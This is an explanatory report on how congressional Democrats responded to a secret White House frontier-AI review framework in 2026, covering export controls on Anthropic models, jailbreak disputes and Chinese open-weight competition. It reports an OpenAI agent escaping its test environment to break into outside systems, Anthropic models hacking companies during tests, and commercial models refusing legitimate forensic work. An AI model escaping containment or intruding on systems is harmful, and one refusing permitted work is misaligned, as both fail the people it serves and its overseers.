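# How Democrats in Congress responded to the White House's voluntary AI model review of August 2026

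## What were Democrats responding to in August 2026?

On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Under the framework, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can let federal officials examine a model before releasing it. President Donald Trump had ordered the work two months earlier. His staff briefed selected companies on the framework but did not publish the text.

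Democrats, who held a minority in both chambers of Congress, responded in several ways. Five senators called the administration's approach "unpredictable" and warned that it could push customers toward Chinese AI. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (the Democrats' organised left wing), accused Trump of being "too busy cashing in". Some senators wanted Congress to write testing rules into law. The order behind the framework, Executive Order 14409, is public, but outsiders know the voluntary framework itself almost entirely from what unnamed people told reporters.

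### The order of June 2

Federal officials were already testing AI models by agreement with the companies when Trump intervened. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had been submitting models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for a few years. In May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would do the same, though the details later disappeared from its website. In June, Gizmodo described CAISI as the government's main AI testing unit and said it also shared information about models' capabilities with the public.

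AI models became better at hacking in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at it that the company at first gave access only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for security holes. Adam Conner traces the executive order to this announcement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique published by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress.

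An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and Trump cited no particular statute as the basis for this one. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) also covers defending government networks and prosecuting computer crime. Section 3 gave the heads of the Treasury, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review of frontier models. War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, and Homeland Security through the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was given a consulting role.

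The officials first had to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which different models get comparable scores, to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Section 3(a) gives that decision to the NSA director, in consultation with several other officials. Read strictly, the order has the director set the threshold but doesn't say who rules on each model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, understands the NSA director to be responsible for designating models too, which is probably what Trump's drafters meant.

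Since the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", a company cannot work out whether its next model will count. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers dated July 9, lists the missing definition of "covered frontier model" among the points Congress might want to consider. The threshold also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below it.

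The other task was the voluntary framework. Trump asked for a procedure through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

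In the order, the 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service described this correctly, but much of the press coverage, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), said they run up to the model's public release. The error may have begun with the White House, since *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai, attributes a similar version to the White House's own summary of the order.

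The difference affects how long a company might wait. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 30, government access could start on August 31. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and general release, so the public might get the model on October 1 or in December. OpenAI went through something like the partner stage before the voluntary framework existed. At the government's request, it previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26 and released them generally on July 9.

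The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A contributor to Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one through this order anyway, since that would take either an existing statute or a new one. The clause limits only what officials do under section 3 and does not restrict other legal powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, in the June 12 directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

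### The July incidents

Between the order and its deadline, two companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16 but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. An agent running on its models had escaped from a closed test environment and got into several outside systems. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left that test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape it.

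These events came too late to have prompted the order, but they drew the attention of a much larger and more worried audience to the voluntary framework. On July 31 a group of watchdog organisations asked Congress to investigate the OpenAI case. The review may also barely cover the stage of development at which the incidents happened. One of the two models behind OpenAI's agent was an internal prototype, and on August 4 officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

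### August 3 and 4

The deadline fell on a Saturday. On the Monday, a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). An official confirmed the same to CBS News without describing the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Rozen, Reuters, 2026) reported that the administration had finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability, and that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics, how results would be reported, or whether any of it would become public. This description sounds more like the classified benchmark than the voluntary framework, and the day's coverage tended to conflate the two.

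None of these reports named an official, and there is no dated public text that could confirm the White House's claim that the work was finished on time.

On Tuesday, August 4, White House staff went through the voluntary framework with companies. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms attended, and other reports also list Google. According to 高, more than ten companies met the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room. Axios referred to "meetings" in the plural, so these counts may describe different meetings.

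Accounts also differ on whether the companies had already seen the text. On the morning of the meeting, Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. Axios had reported the day before that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already given feedback on a draft. Lau and colleagues cite a July 27 report by The Information to the same effect, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 adds that industry sent back "red lines", or marked-up changes. Semafor's sources may have meant the finished version. If not, the accounts conflict, and most of the reporting indicates that an earlier draft had circulated.

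It is also unclear how final the text was. The White House called it complete, and Axios in September called what the companies saw in August the "final copy". Forlini called it the "current draft" and wrote that its status was unclear, noting that people at the meeting had suggested a further event. Mitchell's sources in *SCOOP* (2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, called it an evolving framework that will change with the technology. Most likely, the White House considered the text finished for the purposes of the deadline but expected to keep revising it. In September a White House official told Axios that work with industry on "the implementation of the framework" was still under way.

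### The decision not to publish

Three sources told Axios that the administration would not release the voluntary framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The White House declined to comment to Axios, although 高 reported that it had confirmed the decision. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. By then a coalition from left and right had called for its release, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

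The White House chose to keep the voluntary framework secret, though the law did not require it to. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires officials to publish it. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that if things were unclassified, that did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document is still evolving.

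The first defence is much stronger for the benchmark than for the procedure. A company or foreign government that knew the test questions could prepare a model for them, but it is hard to see what an adversary would gain from learning which office receives an application. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision to block publication disappointing. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that a final agency decision of this kind is a public record.

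Even the companies involved had limited access to the document. Axios reported in September that officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph it, so those companies were working largely from memory.

### What the voluntary framework reportedly contains

The fullest account of the contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, which relies entirely on unnamed sources. They said that the text defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the trained parameters private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A month later, a source summed up the definition for Axios as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model.

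If that account is accurate, the definition has changed from the one in Trump's order, which uses a measured threshold of hacking ability and exempts no type of model. The reported definition could cover dangers other than hacking, and it excludes a whole class of models. Officials may also apply the secret threshold, but no report explains how it would work alongside the reported definition.

The review reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This is the best supported of the unofficial reports. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes it to three people, and Axios heard the same from multiple sources of its own. Mitchell's sources agreed, but said officials had told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models later. The text also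 reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that a pre-release cooperation scheme was never the right tool for those.

The sources said the review would use high-security storage for submitted models and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and no single office would be in charge. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's own staff, which would significantly burden a company that uses its unreleased models for daily work. The phrase could just as well refer to government employees.

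The sources could not tell Axios which organisations would qualify as trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one. According to the September report, the text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would look at their models.

### What a minority in Congress can do about it

Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate in August 2026. Committee chairs, who come from the majority party, decide which hearings to hold and largely control subpoenas, the legal orders that compel witnesses to appear or agencies to hand over documents. Democrats could ask to read the voluntary framework, but they would have needed Republican votes to force the White House to produce it.

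The simplest tool is a letter. Any member can send one, alone or with colleagues, and release it to the press. The five senators did this shortly before the August 4 meeting. Agencies often answer such letters because ignoring members of Congress hurts them politically, but a letter from the minority lacks the legal force of a subpoena. The senior minority member of a committee, known as the ranking member, can also gather evidence informally. In July, Representative Maxine Waters, the ranking Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, invited public comment on how financial firms use AI, though nobody was required to reply.

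Members of the minority can introduce bills, but the majority decides which ones reach the floor. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill on testing frontier models on July 21. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced one on shutting down dangerous systems with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. In the House, 218 members can bypass the leadership by signing a discharge petition, but Democrats in 2026 needed Republican signatures to reach that number. In the Senate, any member can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill immediately, but a single objection defeats the request. Senators often make these requests knowing they will fail, in order to put the objecting side on record.

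The filibuster, the Senate minority's main power, was of little use to Democrats because it blocks bills that lack 60 of 100 votes, and the review needed no new law. The administration had based the review on an executive order and the companies' cooperation. It could also begin without a new budget line, because the order relies on money Congress had already appropriated, as the Congressional Research Service noted. The order doesn't give anyone a right to enforce it in court, either. Conner urged Congress to hold hearings as soon as it returned from its August recess and, if the Republican majority would not, to put the subject at the top of the list for the next Congress, which voters would elect in November.

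## What did the five senators mean by "unpredictable"?

The five Democratic senators dated their letter August 3, the day the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but wrote mostly about events in June. That month the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline, and White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The senators used "unpredictable" to mean that developers and customers could not tell in advance whether the government would restrict a model, and could not find out afterwards which rule officials had applied or what it would take to get the restriction lifted.

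### The letter and the press release

Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led the letter. Four colleagues signed it with her: Mark Kelly (Arizona), Chris Coons (Delaware), Adam Schiff (California) and Mark Warner (Virginia). The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) published the full text. Most of the five work on national security. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and its senior Democrat, and Gillibrand and Kelly sit on both Intelligence and Armed Services. Coons is on Foreign Relations, Appropriations and Judiciary. Schiff is on Judiciary and used to chair the House Intelligence Committee. They are five of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, and other Democrats made quite different demands that summer.

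The senators addressed their letter to six officials: Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They left out the heads of the War and Homeland Security departments, although Trump's order made them and Bessent jointly responsible for the voluntary framework. The choice of recipients is consistent with a letter about the June dispute with Anthropic, in which Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios's office all took part.

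Gillibrand's office issued a press release the next day, and some coverage confused it with the letter. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article, attributes Gillibrand's remark that "current administration policy is a disaster" to the letter. The remark appears only in the press release, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Fortune also quotes a sentence as the senators' own writing that appears only in the release, which says that without consistent policy customers "would be incentivized to migrate" to foreign models. The letter says more cautiously that companies and governments "may hedge" by adopting Chinese or other foreign models. But the senators did assert in their opening paragraph that the administration was already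 strengthening the incentive to use Chinese models, so the two documents differ more in tone than in substance.

### June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was generally available and had heavy protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company says the government explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5, while officials say Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier.

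Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

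On Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote afterwards that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused anything. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

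This was formally a licence requirement, not a shutdown order, but the shutdown seems to have been deliberate. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Rozen and colleagues reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross the same day. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Anthropic offered changes to its safeguards, but the US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and that the company had to make more.

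Lutnick's second letter, sent on June 26, dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with weaker safeguards came back first, presumably because officials could vet its few users.

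OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same Friday to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company and that the limits were more severe than OpenAI had expected. The request to limit the release came from Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices. In Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. None of this reporting mentions a legal order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company acted at the government's request and adds that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The senators were more guarded, writing only that OpenAI had limited access after "discussions with the Administration".

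Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. Lutnick announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the post. A company that had read only Trump's order of four weeks earlier, which included a clause against preclearance, would not have expected the government to approve a model.

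The senators' summary of these weeks gets the dates right but follows Anthropic's account of what was at stake. They wrote that the undisclosed security concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" without saying that this was Anthropic's description, which officials disputed.

### Which law Commerce used

The June 12 directive was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or a comment period. The senators called this "an infrequently used authority", but Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. However, it had never used one to control access to an AI model,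 and no earlier letter had been as broad as this one, which covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

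The regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide rule, because the directive restricted a Canadian nurse as much as a Russian intelligence officer. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export, which is a more basic problem for both grounds. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only the answer, while the model stays on a server. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

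Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the best argument for Commerce in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so if a model's answer helps someone build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be the export. Rozenshtein therefore calls the authority "plausible", but adds that Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

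He wrote this on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the directive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay written with access to the directive's text, finds that the theory does not match the directive, since Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs. The essay also considers a second argument for Commerce, that access might amount to handing over the technology because a foreign laboratory can partly copy a model by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training on the answers. But engineers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner that version as an export.

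Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government instead of asking a court to decide, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts. But one of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23.

### The nine questions

The senators had four complaints about process: officials had not published their standards, their legal authority was unclear, companies could not appeal, and Congress was not properly informed. Seven of the senators' nine questions are about the first three complaints. The last two questions are about the consequences for users and for competition with China.

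| Complaint | What the senators wanted to know | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished standards | How officials decide that a model is a national security risk | 1 |
| | Whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking | 4 |
| | The criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction | 6 |
| Unclear authority | Which laws officials will use, and whether these include export controls on foreigners inside the US | 2 |
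| | Which agencies and officials decide | 3 |
| | The legal basis for demanding changes to a model, and how officials record such demands | 7 |
| No appeal | What notice, deadlines, chance to submit evidence and reconsideration a company gets | 5 |
| Effects | How officials will avoid cutting off users who pose no risk | 8 |
| | Whether the June actions could push customers toward Chinese models | 9 |

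In question 6, probably the hardest to answer, the senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak, a vulnerability that the company can fix, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk. A jailbreak exploits a fault in the safeguards, whereas a capability belongs to the underlying model. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more protection, so the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much of Mythos 5 it exposes. A single test cannot determine that. If Amazon's researchers got one kind of forbidden help out of Fable 5, attackers could get at least that much, but nobody knows how much more a determined group would get.

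Requiring a model that nobody can jailbreak would not help either. Anthropic and many outside experts think such a model is currently impossible to build, so every frontier model would fail that requirement.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
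- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others could find or obtain it.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding scores very low on the first. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

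Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a much worse problem, described by officials, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The two accounts can't both be right. Based on what is public, Anthropic has the better case. It had a large financial stake in its version, but it named the models it had tested, and the experts' open letter supports it. The administration published no evidence.

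The dispute's outcome also suggests that officials came to treat the problem as fixable. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Commerce then let the model back on the market with its underlying capabilities unchanged.

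In the same question, the senators asked for equal treatment of developers with comparable models. The free-market R Street Institute likewise objected in *The Fable Fiasco* that the technique also worked on GPT-5.5, which the government left alone.

The administration did have a rough rule. Nolan cites an official who told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. Two weeks later GPT-5.6 had to do so, which weakens the theory that officials were simply singling out Anthropic. But officials did not explain how they measured a model's level.

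It was even less clear how a restriction could be lifted. On June 12 an official said that the models had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Over the weekend, Sacks wrote that Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. By Monday a source familiar with the administration's thinking was telling Axios that, if nobody could make the models jailbreak-proof, an "attitude fix" might do. Anthropic could do little about the first condition. It could have met the second by changing its software, and the third depends on how officials feel. This evidence comes from unnamed sources and one adviser's post, and may not reflect what officials told the company in private. Still, it supports the word "unpredictable" better than anything the senators cited.

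**Informal demands.** Question 7 concerns changes that officials ask a company to make to a model, "formally or informally", especially under threat of a penalty. One example is the new classifier, which Anthropic says it built while "working closely with the government". The US official said that CAISI and the NSA had demanded further fixes. Commerce kept both models offline throughout. No public document lists what the agencies asked for, so outsiders can't tell how many filters they requested or whether the next developer will have to meet the same standard.

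The senators asked how the administration documents such demands under several federal laws. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions, and the Freedom of Information Act lets the public request them. If an official makes a demand by phone and nobody writes it down, there is no record to preserve or request.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which the senators also cited, normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge agency actions in court. It offers less protection here than the letter implies, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the act, including its chapter on court review, as the text of the 2018 law on GovInfo shows. The Freedom of Information Act still applies. The exemption covers only powers that officials exercise under the export-control law, so it would not obviously cover a request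 like the one Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices made to OpenAI.

**Appeals.** The same exemption explains much of question 5. The directive Anthropic received did not specify the security concern, and the company says it was given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It could apply for licences, but that is hardly a remedy for a product with hundreds of millions of users whose nationality it doesn't know. The senators were asking the administration to voluntarily offer an appeal that Congress had chosen not to require. This is one reason they argued that the review ultimately needs a basis in law.

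### What Congress had been told

The senators did not devote a question to the fourth complaint. They wrote that an administration using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress "fully apprised", and they used the letter to seek that information. They asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. CyberScoop asked the recipients for comment and got no immediate reply, according to its article *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*.

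Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18, while both models were offline. At that point the government had given no official explanation for its action, as Duncan (2026) reported for the Washington Post. The questions, published as Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), covered much of the same ground as the senators' and were more pointed. The representatives asked, for example, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for controls on emerging technology, and whether it had tested competing models against the same standard. The complaint about process was not purely partisan, since Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida signed the House version, although no Republican signed the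 senators' version.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked him about Jassy's warning. He would not confirm or deny it, according to S&P Global (2026), but said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call". He said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also said other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. This partly answers the senators' third question, about who decides, though they did not mention his testimony.

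### The case for the administration

Officials had a serious argument for acting quickly. If they believed that a few prompts could turn a widely available product into a weapon against banks or power grids, they could not reasonably spend months collecting public comments. "Is informed" letters exist for such situations. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

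They also had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

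Some secrecy was also justified. Publishing a working jailbreak teaches people to use it, and Commerce customarily keeps "is informed" letters private. The June arrangement for GPT-5.6 was a stopgap while officials were still designing the voluntary framework, and OpenAI made the model generally available within two weeks.

The senators conceded that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns", but wrote that even "justifiable interventions" can do damage when the process is opaque. They wanted more government attention to some dangers, citing OpenAI's escaped models as proof that Washington "cannot be passive". Their requests under question 5 included standards for emergency action, so they accepted that officials must sometimes act first and explain later.

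The argument about speed holds for the evening of June 12 but is much weaker for August 3, when Commerce had had seven weeks to explain its criteria. As with the voluntary framework, secrecy is easier to justify for technical details than for procedure. Commerce also had a middle option. Mayer Brown points out that it could publish a control in a holding category of its export list, with technical thresholds that every developer could read.

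Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he also gave the senators some of their best evidence. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's order. A developer deciding whether to skip the voluntary review therefore has to consider the risk of another directive like the one on June 12, without knowing what would trigger it.

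## Could unclear American rules push companies toward Chinese AI?

In a letter that Senator Adam Schiff's office published, the five senators warn that customers would stop counting on American models if officials restricted one without notice, or if customers feared that they might. Customers would then "plan around that uncertainty", and some would adopt Chinese open-weight models. The senators also warn that American labs might start "overcorrecting" to stay out of trouble with officials, until their models refuse legitimate work and customers look elsewhere.

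The senators gave one example for each route. After the June 12 directive, a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled. In July, a company under attack used a Chinese model for its forensic work because American models refused to help. The senators named neither company, but both examples involve Z.ai, a Beijing lab listed in Hong Kong and often called Zhipu.

American companies used far more Chinese AI in 2026 than in 2025, but the growth began months before the directive, and price explains most of it better than policy does.

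### Did customers plan around the shutdown?

The first step in the senators' argument is well supported, since Commerce did force two models offline within hours. Some people also seem to have drawn the conclusion the senators feared. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, warned that "your most capable model is now something a government can switch off overnight" and advised treating access to models as an operational risk. The French politician Bruno Retailleau called the episode a "wake-up call" for Europe, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. These statements express concern, but nobody has counted the customers who acted on it.

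The shutdown itself cannot have pushed many companies toward Chinese AI. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched it off, so hardly anyone had built a product that depended on it. The directive did not affect Anthropic's older models, and customers could also switch to OpenAI or Google. Any lasting effect would have to come from fear of further restrictions.

That fear doesn't necessarily push companies toward Chinese AI. The cheapest precaution is a second American supplier, which protects a customer against an order aimed at one company but not against a policy that covers all American suppliers. An open-weight model protects better, because nobody can shut off a model that a company has already downloaded. The voluntary framework also reportedly exempts such models.

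The best open-weight models are Chinese. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Hugging Face finding that a Chinese lab had the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. American releases from Thinking Machines Lab and Meta generally did not match Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot released in July. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), no American lab regularly publishes frontier-quality open-weight models. The last step of the senators' argument therefore depends on this gap in American supply as much as on what officials did in June.

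Unpredictable American rules can also put companies off Chinese models, because Washington might restrict those too. AFP's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese*, from December 2025, quotes an American user who worried that Washington might sanction Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, and said "we don't want to get caught in that trap". Z.ai is already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

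### The share price

The senators had their dates and prices right. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening in Washington, after the Hong Kong exchange had closed for the weekend, so investors could first react on Monday, June 15. Chang's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48% that day and closed at HK$1,457, up 32.8%. This implies a price of about HK$1,097 before the weekend. By the close on Wednesday, June 24, the shares were at HK$2,174, according to The Next Web, 98% above that earlier price.

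But other news also came out that weekend. On Saturday, June 13, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, its most powerful model, with a coding subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. On Monday, JPMorgan and Bank of America raised their bets on the stock, as The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026) reported. Semafor attributes the wider rally in Chinese AI shares to Beijing's measures to expand the use of AI and its plans to make it easier for AI companies to list. Z.ai's shares had also risen more than ninefold from their January flotation price of HK$116.20 by June 12, which suggests they could double again without much help from the Commerce Department.

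The directive probably contributed. The banks were betting partly on Anthropic's absence, and The Next Web quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who thought investors had immediately seen that Anthropic's withdrawal left room for others. It is impossible to say how much, because investors learned of the directive and the new model over the same weekend. One could compare Z.ai's shares with those of other listed Chinese labs that launched nothing that weekend, or check whether Z.ai's shares fell when Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

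Even a clean result would show only what investors expected, since a share price can double whether many customers switch or almost none do. The investment bank Jefferies called GLM-5.2 "a milestone for Chinese AI" but argued that the Fable 5 ban would not bring Chinese labs meaningful revenue, since most businesses use AI through a provider's own interface and don't run open models themselves. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expected Z.ai to remain "deeply unprofitable".

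### The forensic work

The breached company was Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agent attacked between July 9 and 13. Its staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first sent the log to leading commercial models. Because it was full of real attack commands and malicious code, the providers' filters could not distinguish the investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

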